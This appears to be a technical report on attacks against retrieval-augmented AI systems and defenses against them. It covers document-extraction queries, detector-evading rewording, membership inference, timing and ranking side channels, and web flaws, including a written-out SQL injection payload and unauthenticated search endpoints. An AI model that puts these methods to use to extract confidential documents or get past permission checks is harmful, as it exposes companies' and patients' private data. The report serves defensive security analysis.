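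Coşğun and colleagues tested SNAPRAG on five systems, each with 1,000 documents and a small language model. It recovered half of a collection after 208 questions in the easiest case and 997 in the hardest. If the number of questions grew in proportion to the collection, extracting half of the engineer's 9,000 chunks would take about 1,900 to 9,000 questions. This estimate is rough because the number also depends on how many chunks each search returns, but it suggests that an attacker would need more than 1,250 questions.

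### What the percentages measure

The benchmark's retrieval score is easy to misread. It divides the number of different chunks retrieved over the whole attack by the total number returned, counting repeats:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{different chunks retrieved}}{\text{all chunks returned}}.$$

Qi and colleagues report these scores as averages over their four collections, both for a plain search and for one that discards chunks below a minimum similarity to the question.

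| Attack | Plain search | With similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random words and word fragments | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random points in embedding space | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |

DGEA's score of 60.9 percent is the share of returned chunks that were different from one another, not the share of the collection it took. At the example company, 200 questions return 1,000 chunks. The same score would give the engineer 609 different chunks, or 6.8 percent of those she is allowed to read. Random results would have given her about 947.

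The score also tends to fall as an attack progresses. After one question, 5 out of 5 chunks are new, so the score is 100 percent. After 4,100 questions with random results, the engineer would have 90 percent of her chunks, but the score would be only about 40 percent because most results would be repeats. The scores are useful for comparing attacks that put the same number of questions to the same collection, but not for judging how much a company would lose.

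IKEA's rise from 24.5 to 31.3 percent shows another difficulty. A threshold is unlikely to help an attacker find more chunks, but it reduces the number returned, so the score can rise if the threshold removes more repeats than new chunks.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar measure, dividing by the largest number of documents their questions could retrieve. Each search returned 5 documents, so 200 questions could retrieve at most 1,000. The next table converts some of the best results from three studies into shares of the whole collection.

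| Study | Attack and collection | Questions | Different documents recovered | Size of the collection | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | PoR, Enron emails | 200 | About 883 | 577,401 | 0.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | PoR, medical articles | 200 | About 605 | 3,633 | 17% |
| Lyu and colleagues | ALDEN, medical dialogues | 250 | 688 | 200,000 | 0.3% |
| Coşğun and colleagues | SNAPRAG, scientific articles | 1,000 | 969 | 1,000 | 97% |

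PoR's published score was 88.3 percent on the emails and 60.5 percent on the medical articles, yet the share of the article collection it extracted was about a hundred times as large as the share of the email collection. SNAPRAG's 97 percent does measure the share of the collection extracted, but the attacker was allowed as many questions as there were documents. None of these results shows that someone can copy a large collection with a few hundred questions. That many questions may be enough for a small collection, and many companies' collections are small.

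The results for DGEA also differ between studies. It had the highest score in the benchmark, but in the tests by Zhang and colleagues it retrieved the fewest new documents, between 5 and 17 percent of the possible number. Their search applied a similarity threshold from the start, which may explain much of the gap, since a threshold also hurt DGEA badly in the benchmark. A mismatch between embedding models would hurt it too. The lower figures are probably closer to what an outsider could expect, since she would not normally know which embedding model a company uses.

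### Defenses that check one question or answer

A similarity threshold works mainly against gibberish questions. In the medical conversations, Qi and colleagues found that the similarity between questions and the chunks they retrieved was typically about 0.2 for DGEA and 0.4 for CopyBreak and IKEA, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A threshold of 0.3 therefore removed many of DGEA's results while leaving most of CopyBreak's and IKEA's.

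Raising the threshold to 0.5 or more stopped nearly every attack, but the search then missed many chunks that ordinary users needed. An engineer who types "noise from pump?" may get no answer, because her question also matches the manual poorly. Since IKEA's questions resemble the staff's, a threshold high enough to block IKEA will also block many questions from staff.

A second language model can also read each question and reject any that looks like an extraction attempt. In the benchmark, this blocked most questions that asked for a copy but had no effect on IKEA, whose questions contain no such request.

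Zhang and colleagues tested a detector of this kind on financial texts, using DeepSeek-V3 to generate the answers. When a question looked suspicious, the detector removed the request to copy and let the rest of the question through. They then disguised the request as part of a reasoning task and added a second detector, which blocked answers that closely matched the retrieved text. The table gives the leakage as a percentage of the maximum possible. GEN-PIDE is their version of a 2024 attack, with a language model choosing the terms to ask about.

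| Attack | No detector | Question detector | Question detector, disguised request | Both detectors, disguised request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-PIDE | 57.5% | 0.2% | 59.6% | 26.5% |
| PoR | 48.7% | 0.2% | 57.9% | 26.9% |
| RAG-Thief | 30.3% | 2.0% | 23.1% | 9.0% |
| DGEA | 7.5% | 0.8% | 12.6% | 5.0% |

The detector recognized the wording of known attacks. For three of the four, a new wording brought leakage back to at least its original level, so the apparent success in the first two columns is misleading. The answer detector was harder to evade because it compared the answer with the retrieved text and did not have to infer the user's intent. Even so, PoR and GEN-PIDE still obtained nearly half as much as they had without it.

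Both detectors can block legitimate work. An engineer may need the exact wording of a safety procedure, and a lawyer usually needs the exact wording of a clause. A system that blocks quotations from its documents would be of little use to either.

General safety filters are less effective. Coşğun and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for unsafe content, to check prompts and answers. It blocked 40.8 percent of SNAPRAG's questions on one system but only 1.2 percent on another. SNAPRAG still recovered between 50.7 and 96.3 percent of the five collections.

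*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) proposes CanaryRAG, which tries to detect extraction while the system is running. The evaluation also covers false alarms and the quality of answers to harmless questions. Every detector needs this test because nearly all questions are harmless. If the example company's staff ask 200 questions a day and a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of them, someone has to handle two false alarms a day, probably for years before a real attack.

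### Summaries and rewritten documents

An operator can also have the model summarize the retrieved text instead of quoting it. Qi and colleagues found that this consistently made answers less like the source. In tests with random questions on a Vietnamese medical collection, the overlap between the answers and the retrieved text fell from 100 to about 4 percent.

Lyu and colleagues found that summarizing the documents before passing them to the model barely reduced the number of chunks ALDEN recovered. When Zhang and colleagues did the same, leakage fell significantly. The results may differ because the studies counted different things as leaks. Zhang and colleagues looked for long stretches of copied text, while ALDEN targets personal details such as phone numbers, which a summary can keep even if it changes every sentence around them.

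Summaries also make answers worse for legitimate users. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the summarizer made answers less faithful to the documents because it removed context that the model needed. More generally, they found that systems that stuck more closely to their sources tended to leak more. This trade-off is hard to avoid because users want the model to reproduce what the documents say.

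A more thorough option is to rewrite the whole collection before indexing it, so the search can't return the original wording. This was the most effective defense against copied text in an additional test by Qi and colleagues. They consider it too expensive for large collections, estimating that 517,000 Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. Rewriting the 26,000 *Harry Potter* passages cost about $34 and took about 30 hours. At that rate, the example company could rewrite its 10,000 chunks for about $13 in half a day.

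Price therefore matters less to a small company than two other problems: the rewritten documents still contain the same facts, and they may contain new mistakes. Rewriting could help a publisher protect its wording, but it would do little for a company whose secret is a fact, such as the pressure at which its new pump fails.

### What natural questions obtain

An attacker who only wants the facts doesn't have to ask the system to copy text. RAGCrawler, the attack presented in *Connect the Dots* (2026), records the people and things mentioned in each answer and the links between them. It then looks for gaps in this map and writes an ordinary question about one of them. The paper reports average coverage of 66.8 percent with 1,000 questions.

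Coşğun and colleagues ran RAGCrawler on their five systems. It recovered the wording of at most 1.0 percent of the documents, but the searches behind its useful answers had retrieved between 38.4 and 84.1 percent of them. On one system, RAGCrawler reached more documents than SNAPRAG did, although SNAPRAG copied far more text.

The higher figures overstate the loss because they count every document that the search returned for a useful answer, even if the model used only one sentence from one of them. Suppose the engineer asks which material the company uses for pump seals. The search returns five chunks and the model answers "nitrile rubber". The coverage measure counts all five chunks, but she has learned one fact. The lower figures understate the loss because they exclude answers that convey the whole content of a chunk in different words.

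Natural questions get past most of the defenses above. Question blocking had no effect on IKEA in the benchmark. Instructing the model not to reveal raw or private text reduced copying in most of the other attacks but did less against IKEA. Summarizing made IKEA's answers less similar to the documents, but a good summary still gives the attacker the information they asked for.

### Limits and monitoring

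An attacker's naturally worded question can be impossible to tell from an employee's, because an employee might really have asked it. The evidence of an attack lies in the whole series of questions, so a defense has to track what each user has asked for or received.

The simplest version is a daily limit. If the engineer may ask 50 questions a day, she needs at least 36 days to retrieve all 9,000 chunks, or about 82 days to retrieve 90 percent of them if the results are random. If the company has 100 employees, its 200 questions a day average two per person, so most people would never notice the limit, but someone preparing a long report might reach it by midday. An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts. Five accounts with the same rights would reduce the 82 days to about 16.

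A limit on the number of questions does little to stop an attacker who wants only 80 chunks. It also doesn't distinguish someone who asks 50 questions about one machine from someone who asks about 50 different machines.

The retrieval service can make that distinction if it records which chunks it has sent to each user. It needs to store only the chunk numbers, not their text. An engineer doing her job tends to return to the same subjects, so many of her results will be chunks she has seen before. An extraction attack succeeds only if it keeps retrieving new chunks, so an attacker can't hide this pattern by wording her questions more naturally.

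The company could then limit new chunks instead of questions. With a limit of 100 new chunks a day, copying all 9,000 would take at least 90 days, while an employee could reread familiar material as often as she liked. The company would have to make exceptions for new employees, who read widely in their first weeks and find almost everything new. An unusual total should probably prompt a conversation with the employee's manager rather than lock her out.

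A patient attacker can partly evade monitoring. Zhang and colleagues consider 200 questions realistic for an attacker who wants to avoid attention. At the example company, that would yield at most 1,000 chunks, a ninth of what the engineer is allowed to read. She could repeat this next quarter, unless the retrieval service keeps its count for longer than a quarter.

### What permission checks contribute

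If the system searches with the engineer's own access rights, none of these attacks can reach HR's 1,000 chunks. DGEA can search for the point farthest from everything she has recovered, and RAGCrawler can find a gap in its map where the salary memo should be, but the filter removes the memo whatever the question.

The check applies to each chunk separately and doesn't limit how many permitted chunks she retrieves, so her 8,000th passes as easily as her first. In practice, permission to read a document through the assistant lets her copy it gradually.

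Permissions and monitoring therefore protect against different users. The contractor may read only 100 chunks, so he could retrieve all of them with 20 questions at best, or 90 of them with about 45 if the results were random. He would stay under any sensible limit on questions, but the company can lose only 100 chunks through his account. The engineer can take 90 times as much, but she has to ask hundreds or thousands of questions. The company's largest exposure is to its ordinary staff, because they may all read the same 6,000 chunks. Moving documents that few people need out of that shared set would reduce what any single account can copy.

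## Learning about documents without reading them

An attacker can sometimes learn something valuable without seeing any of a document's text. Suppose the engineer has heard a rumor that the company will close its Leeds office. If the assistant's behavior shows that HR has a file on the subject, she has learned most of what she wanted to know.

### Testing whether a document is in the collection

In membership inference, the attacker already has a document, or knows roughly what it contains, and wants to know whether the system's collection includes it. For example, learning that an addiction clinic's chatbot draws on someone's discharge letter reveals that the person was a patient there. Mu and colleagues explain that such attacks originally targeted a model's training data. In RAG they work because the system tends to answer more accurately when the collection contains the document.

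The attack can miss a document that is in the collection or report one that isn't, so measuring its accuracy takes two rates. The true positive rate is the share of documents in the collection that the attack reports as present. The false positive rate is the share of documents outside the collection that it reports as present.

The simplest attack, used in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024), is to ask the system whether a passage appears in its context. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) repeated this attack in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and found it was right 52 to 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also used GPT-4o as a detector, and it flagged all of these questions.

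The Interrogation Attack asks ordinary questions that should be hard to answer without the document. A language model first reads the attacker's copy of the document, then writes a one-line summary and 30 yes-or-no questions. Each query combines the summary, which helps the search find the document, with one of the questions. For a paper on a proximity sensor for ball-shaped robots, one query described the sensor and then asked whether such robots typically have a sealed outer shell.

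A second model, which also has the document, writes the correct answers. The attacker then sends the 30 queries to the target system and compares its replies $r_i$ with the correct answers $g_i$:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[r_i = g_i] - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[r_i = \text{don't know}]\Big).$$

A correct answer adds one point, a wrong answer adds nothing, and "I don't know" subtracts $\lambda$ points because it is stronger evidence than a wrong answer that the document is missing. The total is then divided by the number of questions. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a system that gives 26 correct answers, 3 wrong answers and 1 "I don't know" scores 0.85. A system that gives 12 correct answers, 6 wrong answers and 12 "I don't know" responses scores 0.20.

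Finally, the attacker needs a threshold. She runs the same test on similar documents that she knows are not in the collection, and picks a score that only, say, 1 percent of them exceed. The advertised figure of 30 questions per document does not include this step. Estimating a 1 percent rate takes at least 100 outside documents, or 3,000 questions, unless she can calibrate the test on a copy of the system.

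Naseh and colleagues tested the attack on three scientific and medical collections, using 1,000 documents from inside each collection and 1,000 from outside. Four fairly small models wrote the answers. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the attack correctly identified 25.9 to 90.9 percent of the documents that were in the collections, depending on the model and the collection. Preparing the questions and answers cost less than 2 cents per document. The GPT-4o detector flagged only 1.2 percent of the queries.

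Most of the false positives occurred either because the collection held a similar document or because the model already knew the answer. The question about the robots' outer shell looks vulnerable to both problems.

### How often a positive result is wrong

Half of the documents in that test were in the collection. *E-MIA* (2026) uses the same even split to test a newer attack, which gives the system a kind of exam. A real attacker may have a long list of candidates, few of which are in the collection.

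If a share $\pi$ of the candidates is in the collection, the share of positive results that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table applies this to 1,000 candidates at a false positive rate of 1 percent, using the best and worst true positive rates that Naseh and colleagues measured.

| Candidates in the collection | Expected false positives | Positives that are wrong, best case | Positives that are wrong, worst case |
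|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1% | 4% |
| 100 | 9 | 9% | 26% |
| 10 | 10 | 52% | 79% |
| 1 | 10 | 92% | 97% |

With 10 real members among 1,000 candidates, even the best version of the attack reports more false matches than true ones. Asking another 30 questions about each match would be of limited help, because a similar document in the collection that caused a false positive will probably cause one again.

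The attack is much better at confirming a suspicion. If a journalist has one leaked memo and thinks there's about a 50 percent chance it's genuine, a positive result would, in the best case, make them 99 percent sure. A publisher could use the attack to check whether a company has indexed a particular book without a license.

A working permission filter blocks all of these attacks, so an engineer who asks 30 questions about the salary memo gets the same answers whether or not HR filed it. Membership inference mainly threatens systems like the clinic's chatbot, where people may query a collection but not open its files.

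### Signals that cross a permission filter

Documents that the filter removes can still affect other parts of the system. The table lists what each signal could reveal and how well established that signal is.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Access denied" instead of "not found" | That a particular document exists | Plausible wherever the system gives both replies |
| A shortened list of results | That forbidden chunks lie close to the question | Plausible where the service filters after the search and shows its sources |
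| Titles in citations | A forbidden document's name | Plausible where the code that builds citations skips the permission check |
| Ranking statistics | Whether other people's documents contain a given word | Demonstrated on ordinary search engines |
| Response time of an answer cache | That somebody asked about a topic | Demonstrated on a cache of a kind that RAG systems can use |
| Response time of the model's cache | Parts of another user's prompt | Demonstrated on software for running RAG systems |
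| Response time of the vector index | That many forbidden chunks lie close to the question | Plausible |

The first signal is a refusal that reveals a document exists, such as "you don't have permission to view this." Login pages can reveal accounts in a similar way. If a site replies "wrong password" for a real account and "no such user" for an invented one, anyone can test a list of email addresses, an attack called account enumeration. With a document assistant, the attacker doesn't need an exact name, because she can ask about closing the Leeds office in her own words. Copilot gave this kind of reply in the "Project Bunny" test, although the text was blocked by a confidentiality label rather than a missing permission. The same reply about HR's files would confirm the rumor about the Leeds office.

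A shortened source list can leak information even without a message. Suppose the service picks the five best chunks and then removes the forbidden ones. The engineer asks about closing the Bristol office and sees five sources, then asks about Leeds and sees two. Apparently, three chunks that she isn't allowed to read were close to her second question. They could come from a closure plan or from the Leeds holiday schedule. If the service fetches 25 candidates, it can still fill all five places unless at least 21 of them are forbidden, so the signal mostly disappears for her. The contractor, who gets short lists all the time, can infer very little from another one.

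This resembles blind SQL injection, in which an attacker adds a condition to a website's database query and can see only whether the page changes or slows down. He works out the data by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first digit of a number is above 4. Similarity search is much less useful to him because it doesn't evaluate conditions. A chunk about next year's raises lies close to the query "are raises above 5 percent?" whatever the figure is, so the engineer can discover that the memo exists but not how large the raises are.

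### Ranking statistics shared by everyone

Keyword search can reveal more. Many search engines give rare words more weight than common ones, and count how common a word is over everyone's documents. Wang, Grubbs and colleagues, in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*, give a simple version of the weight of a word $t$:

$$\text{idf}(t) = 1 + \log\frac{N}{\text{df}(t) + 1},$$

where $N$ is the number of documents in the index and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number that contain the word.

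Suppose the engineer suspects that HR has a secret project called Kestrel. She files two short documents, one containing only "Kestrel" and the other only a random string, and searches for each term. If nobody else has used the name, both documents score about 9.5 in an index of 10,000 chunks. If eight of HR's chunks also contain it, her Kestrel document scores about 7.9. The search returns only her own file, as the permissions require, but she can tell from the lower score that other people are writing about Kestrel.

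Wang and colleagues successfully used this attack on GitHub and two smaller services, one of which closed in 2017. GitHub had split its index into many parts, and an attacker's document reveals only what is in its own part, so they added documents until they had one in each of 191 parts. This took 104 hours with a single account. In a controlled test, they then identified every planted word with no false alarms. The attack didn't work for short words, because almost any string of four or five characters occurs somewhere on GitHub, but the false alarm rate fell below 0.5 percent for strings of nine or more characters.

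The attack recovers secrets by guessing them whole. If an attacker knows the first six and last four digits of a credit card number, a million possibilities remain. Blind SQL injection could settle which is right in about 20 yes-or-no questions, while this attack has to try them one at a time. Wang and colleagues say that one account could do so in under a day for one part of the index, but at their own rate of 120,000 guesses a day it would take more than eight days. (Card numbers contain a check digit, which rules out nine-tenths of the possibilities and would bring the time back under a day.)

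Hiding the scores doesn't solve the problem, because the order of search results can also leak information. On GitHub, two of the attackers' own documents switched order once another user's file contained the word.

A search that uses only embeddings doesn't have this flaw, because the similarity between a question and a chunk depends only on those two texts. But many RAG systems also run a keyword search, which may use shared statistics, and merge the two rankings. An engineer who sees only the model's answer would find the signal hard to read, but one who sees a ranked list of sources or can call the search function directly is in much the same position as a GitHub user.

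### Response times

A semantic cache is an answer cache that also matches questions with a similar meaning. It returns a saved answer in milliseconds, while a new answer takes longer because the model has to generate it. *Mirage* (2026) demonstrates attacks that use this time difference to find out whether somebody has asked about a topic, and which of 10 or 40 candidate topics it was. A fast answer about closing the Leeds office reveals that a colleague has asked about the subject. It doesn't show that a file about it exists, although at a small company the colleague's interest may be nearly as informative.

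The model's own cache saves intermediate calculations for text it has already processed, so a prompt that begins with the same text starts producing its answer sooner. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*, found that RAG largely hides this timing difference, because each user's prompt begins with different instructions or conversation history. The gap between an attacker's right and wrong guesses fell from 17.68 milliseconds to 0.06.

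However, newer software can reuse a chunk's calculations wherever the chunk appears in the prompt. Sun and colleagues used the timing of this process to recover other users' prompts, with as few as 63 requests per word or word fragment. They succeeded every time in some tests where the possible values were limited. The attack exposes prompts rather than stored documents, but a prompt can be just as sensitive, such as an HR officer's request to draft a dismissal letter.

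*CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the timing gap between cached and uncached prompts depends on the hardware and disappears on a busy system, where every request has to wait. The vector index could also leak through timing, for instance if a search takes longer because it has to skip many forbidden chunks.

### Uniform replies and separate indexes

The usual remedy for account enumeration is to give the same reply whether or not the account exists. Similarly, the assistant could say "I found nothing that you can read on this subject" whether or not HR has a file. But then a legitimate user who needs a document and could easily get permission never learns that it exists. The company could show titles and a "request access" button for ordinary restricted files, and keep the uniform reply for the few whose existence is itself secret.

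Uniform wording doesn't hide differences in response time. The *Mirage* defense checks for bursts of nearly identical questions that run through a list of candidates, and delays the cached answers to them. In its tests, the attacks did no better than guessing, and no ordinary question was delayed. The defense might miss an attacker who asks only one question a day.

Separate indexes remove more of the signals at once. *Permission-based Index Clustering for Secure Multi-User Search* (Micheli, Margaritis and Anastasiadis, 2015) states that a shared index keeps documents confidential if everyone who uses it is allowed to search all the documents in it. The example company could meet this condition with separate indexes for all staff, engineering and HR. HR's files could then not affect the number or order of an engineer's results. A separate answer cache for each group would extend this protection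 to response times, but the company would have to pay for another model call when two groups ask the same question.

For large services with many small customers, separate indexes are expensive, and a customer with few documents has poor word statistics. Wang and colleagues suggest taking the statistics from public text instead. Word statistics for all of English Wikipedia would need about 250 megabytes, and searches slowed by about 1 percent.

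### Detecting a question that is too close

These measures don't help the clinic, whose chatbot has to search the patient records to answer. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector for that case, called Mirabel. It relies on the fact that a membership question is usually extremely close to one document and not to any others.

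For each question, Mirabel takes the similarity to every document and calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, leaving out the best match. It then estimates how high the best of $n$ ordinary similarities would normally get, and flags the question if the best match exceeds

$$\tau = \mu + \sigma\left(\sqrt{2\ln n} + \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\ln n}}\right),$$

where $c$ is about 2.97 for the 5 percent significance level that Choi and colleagues used. With 10,000 chunks, the limit is about five standard deviations above the mean. Mirabel doesn't refuse a flagged question. It removes the best match and lets the model answer from the rest, as if that document had never been in the collection.

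This defense reduced the Interrogation Attack's average accuracy from 84.6 to 53.4 percent, where guessing would score 50. A GPT-4o detector had caught fewer than 2 percent of the attack's questions about documents in the collection.

The harm falls on people who ask precise questions. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the share of searches that returned a passage with the answer fell from 22.2 to 17.2 percent, but the share of correct answers fell only from 27.2 to 25.3 percent. Choi and colleagues explain that ordinary questions draw on several documents, so the system can do without one. That is often true of Wikipedia, which they used as the collection, but less often of a company's documents. If only one manual gives the pressure rating of a particular pump, an engineer who asks about that pump by name may not get the page she needs.

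Hiding the document might also reveal that it exists. If a vague question about a patient gets a good answer and a more precise one gets none, an attacker who knows how Mirabel works could take this as a sign that it is hiding the patient's record.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a detector. It requires the system to add randomness, so that its output hardly depends on any single document. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections that differ in one document. A randomized system $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outputs $O$,

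$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. If $O$ is the set of answers that make an attacker say "present", the definition limits her directly:

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 2$, a negligible $\delta$ and a false positive rate of 1 percent, no attack can have a true positive rate above 7.4 percent. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the formula gives 148 percent, which sets no limit because a rate can't exceed 100 percent.

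Arzanipour and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each chunk's similarity score before choosing the top $k$. They conclude that an attacker's true and false positive rates could then differ by at most $\delta$, but this bound leaves out $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the rates can differ by as much as 0.76 when the false positive rate is 12 percent.

The proposed noise has an average size of $1/\varepsilon$, or 0.5 when $\varepsilon$ is 2. Similarity scores lie between −1 and 1, and relevant chunks often score only a few tenths higher than irrelevant ones. With thousands of chunks, some irrelevant ones will get a large boost by chance, so the top five will be close to a random selection.

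The guarantee also weakens with every answer. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, a total $\varepsilon$ budget of 2 allowed an attacker 20 questions at 0.1 each. *Private-RAG* (2025) describes a stopping rule that tracks the running total and halts the system when the budget is used up. If the example company's staff shared a 20-question budget, their 200 questions a day would use it up in the first tenth of the day.

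Choi and colleagues compared the share of correct answers on two sets of questions, with five retrieved chunks.

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 27.2% | 73.0% |
| Mirabel | 25.3% | 70.0% |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 2$ | 3.0% | 25.5% |

Their private system added noise only while the model was writing the answer. It left the choice of chunks unprotected, so it didn't provide the full privacy guarantee, and it still lost most of its accuracy. The Interrogation Attack was right 66.7 percent of the time against it, so it gave less protection than Mirabel.

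Newer methods lose less usefulness. Tang (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, passes the model privately chosen keywords and reports a strong balance between privacy and usefulness. But *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) reports that one differentially private method beat using no documents only when its formal guarantee was practically empty. The paper measures perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the correct text better. On Enron emails, a small model scored 3.31 without documents and 2.87 with ordinary RAG. The private method scored 42.17 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 4.22 at $\varepsilon = 5$, and it beat the model without documents only at $\varepsilon = 10$ and above. At those settings, it still prevented most or all of the leaks in that test.

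Differential privacy suits questions about patterns across many patients, such as which side effects are common, because no single record should matter much to the answer. If the clinic's chatbot mostly answers questions like these, the clinic might accept some loss of quality. But the example company's staff want the one manual that covers their pump, and a system whose answers hardly depend on any single document can't reliably provide it.

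## Web application flaws in the retrieval interface

An attacker can also skip the chat window and send requests directly to the retrieval service. Any browser can display the requests that a web page makes, so the attacker can copy one, change a word and send it again. If the service doesn't check the altered request properly, it may return a confidential document, such as a salary memo, without running the language model. Web developers knew about such flaws, and how to fix them, long before RAG.

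### Fetching a document by its identifier

When the assistant cites a source, the user can click the citation to read the passage. The browser then asks for the chunk by its number:

```
GET /chunks/4711
Authorization: (the engineer's token)
```

Suppose the code behind this endpoint (an address where a service accepts one kind of request) does the following:

```
if signed_in(user):
    return chunk(4711)
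```

The code authenticates the engineer but doesn't check whether she may read this chunk. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software flaws, calls this broken object-level authorization. The repair is one more condition:

```
if signed_in(user) and may_read(user, chunk(4711)):
    return chunk(4711)
```

If the company numbers its chunks from 1 to 10,000, a short program can request each one in turn. At ten requests a second, the engineer would have exact copies of all 10,000 in about 17 minutes, including HR's 1,000. An extraction attack would need thousands of questions to get most of the 9,000 chunks she is already allowed to read.

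Random identifiers prevent this kind of enumeration. The usual kind, a version 4 UUID, contains 122 random bits. To hit one of HR's 1,000 chunks by guessing, the engineer would need on average about

$$\frac{2^{122}}{1{,}000} \approx 5 \times 10^{33}$$

requests, which would take more than $10^{20}$ years at a million a second.

An attacker may not have to guess a file's random identifier to read the file. Corgea's *Cross-User File Access via Unchecked file_id in Folder Knowledge* describes a flaw in Open WebUI, a self-hosted AI platform. The platform's random file identifiers appeared in chat citations, shared conversations, web addresses and browser histories. Anyone who had the identifier of another user's file could add that file to their own folder and ask the assistant to summarize it. Open WebUI removed such files from folders only when somebody listed the folders, and by then the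 model could already have summarized them.

A second way in was through knowledge bases, which are named collections of files. Open WebUI let the owner of a knowledge base read and overwrite any file linked to it, but didn't check her rights to a file before she linked it. She could therefore gain read and write access to a file by linking it.

Without a permission check, a random identifier works like a password that the system displays in its own links. It also stays valid when someone's rights change. The HR officer who moved to engineering would still have the memo's address in her browser history, and it would work even after the index had picked up her new permissions.

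Search endpoints can also lack permission checks. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44560* (2026) lists five paths in Open WebUI's code that turned a reference to a file or collection into model context, three of which searched the vector database without checking permissions. The code checked that the user could read a file before sending the whole file to the model, but not before searching it for relevant chunks, which was the default. Version 0.9.0 fixed this, but Lutra Security's *Cross-user file content disclosure via request-scoped direct model knowledge metadata* (2026) records another unchecked path, which remained open until version 0.11.0.

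Corgea advises checking permissions everywhere the code attaches a file. That closes the known gaps, but a programmer who adds another code path can forget the check again. It is safer to put the check and the database query in one function and make that function the program's only way to reach the documents, as in Microsoft's gatekeeper design.

### A tenant name from the client

In a system with several tenants, each search has to specify whose documents to include. A careless design gets this from the request:

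```
POST /search
Authorization: (the engineer's token)
{"query": "next year's raises", "department": "engineering"}
```

The service then builds its filter from what it received:

```
filter = {"department": request.department}
```

The web page may offer the engineer only her own department, but she can change "engineering" to "hr" before sending the request. The filter will then correctly return HR's chunks. The repair is to take the value from her verified sign-in token:

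```
filter = {"department": token.department}
```

Some users belong to two departments and need to choose between them. Their requests can name a department, provided the service checks it against the list in the user's token.

Databases can have a similar flaw in their own permission checks. Cyborg's *Tenant Isolation Keeps Breaking in Vector Databases*, a vendor's summary of an advisory from the security company HiddenLayer, describes four of these flaws in the vector database Chroma. One check established what a user was allowed to do, but not in which tenant's collection. The old version of the API didn't pass a tenant name to the permission check. According to Cyborg, the advisory brought the number of tenant isolation bypasses documented since March 2026 in vector databases and related software to 13.

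Old versions of the retrieval API are worth testing separately, because developers often keep them running for customers who haven't upgraded, and an attacker can choose which version to call.

### An endpoint without a login

Sometimes the service doesn't check who is asking at all:

```
POST /search
{"query": "next year's raises"}
```

This request carries no token, so the service has no user permissions to apply. If the service runs the search anyway, it will probably use its own account, which can read all 10,000 chunks. Anyone who can reach this address over the network can exploit this flaw, whereas the other two require a company account.

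Developers can create such a gap by adding an endpoint for testing, or for another program that they expect to be its only caller. They can avoid it by having the server refuse every request without a valid token, except at a short list of public addresses:

```
if path not in public_paths and not signed_in(user):
    refuse()
```

With this rule, a forgotten endpoint stays closed. A program can also test for the flaw easily by sending, without a token, every request listed in the interface's documentation. Any response other than a refusal needs an explanation.

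### User text in a filter or query

A service can identify the engineer correctly, take her department from her token and still lose control of the filter. Suppose she can narrow a search by topic, and the service inserts her text into a database query:

```
WHERE department = 'engineering' AND topic = '[her text]'
```

She types `pumps' OR 'a' = 'a`, and the database receives:

```
WHERE department = 'engineering' AND topic = 'pumps' OR 'a' = 'a'
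```

In this SQL injection, the query returns every chunk in the collection because SQL evaluates AND before OR and the last condition is always true.

The standard repair is a parameterized query, in which the program sends the command and the values separately:

```
WHERE department = ? AND topic = ?
```

The database now looks for a topic literally called `pumps' OR 'a' = 'a` and finds nothing.

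RAG libraries have repeatedly lacked safeguards against SQL injection. NVD's *CVE-2025-1793 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's catalog of software flaws, records SQL injection in several vector-database connectors in LlamaIndex, a library for building RAG systems. Checkmarx's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command ('SQL Injection')* lists eight affected packages and a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-1793*, the connectors inserted filter values, document identifiers, search terms and field names directly into query text. The patches used parameterized queries where the database supported them, and otherwise cleaned the text or checked the names.

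The score reflects a bad case, since what an attacker can read depends on how an application uses the library, as NVD notes. A company whose users can't set filters or supply identifiers would be at much less risk than one that passes users' text directly to the library. Tenable's *CVE-2025-1750* (2025) describes a severe LlamaIndex flaw in which a manipulated document identifier let an attacker read and write files on the server.

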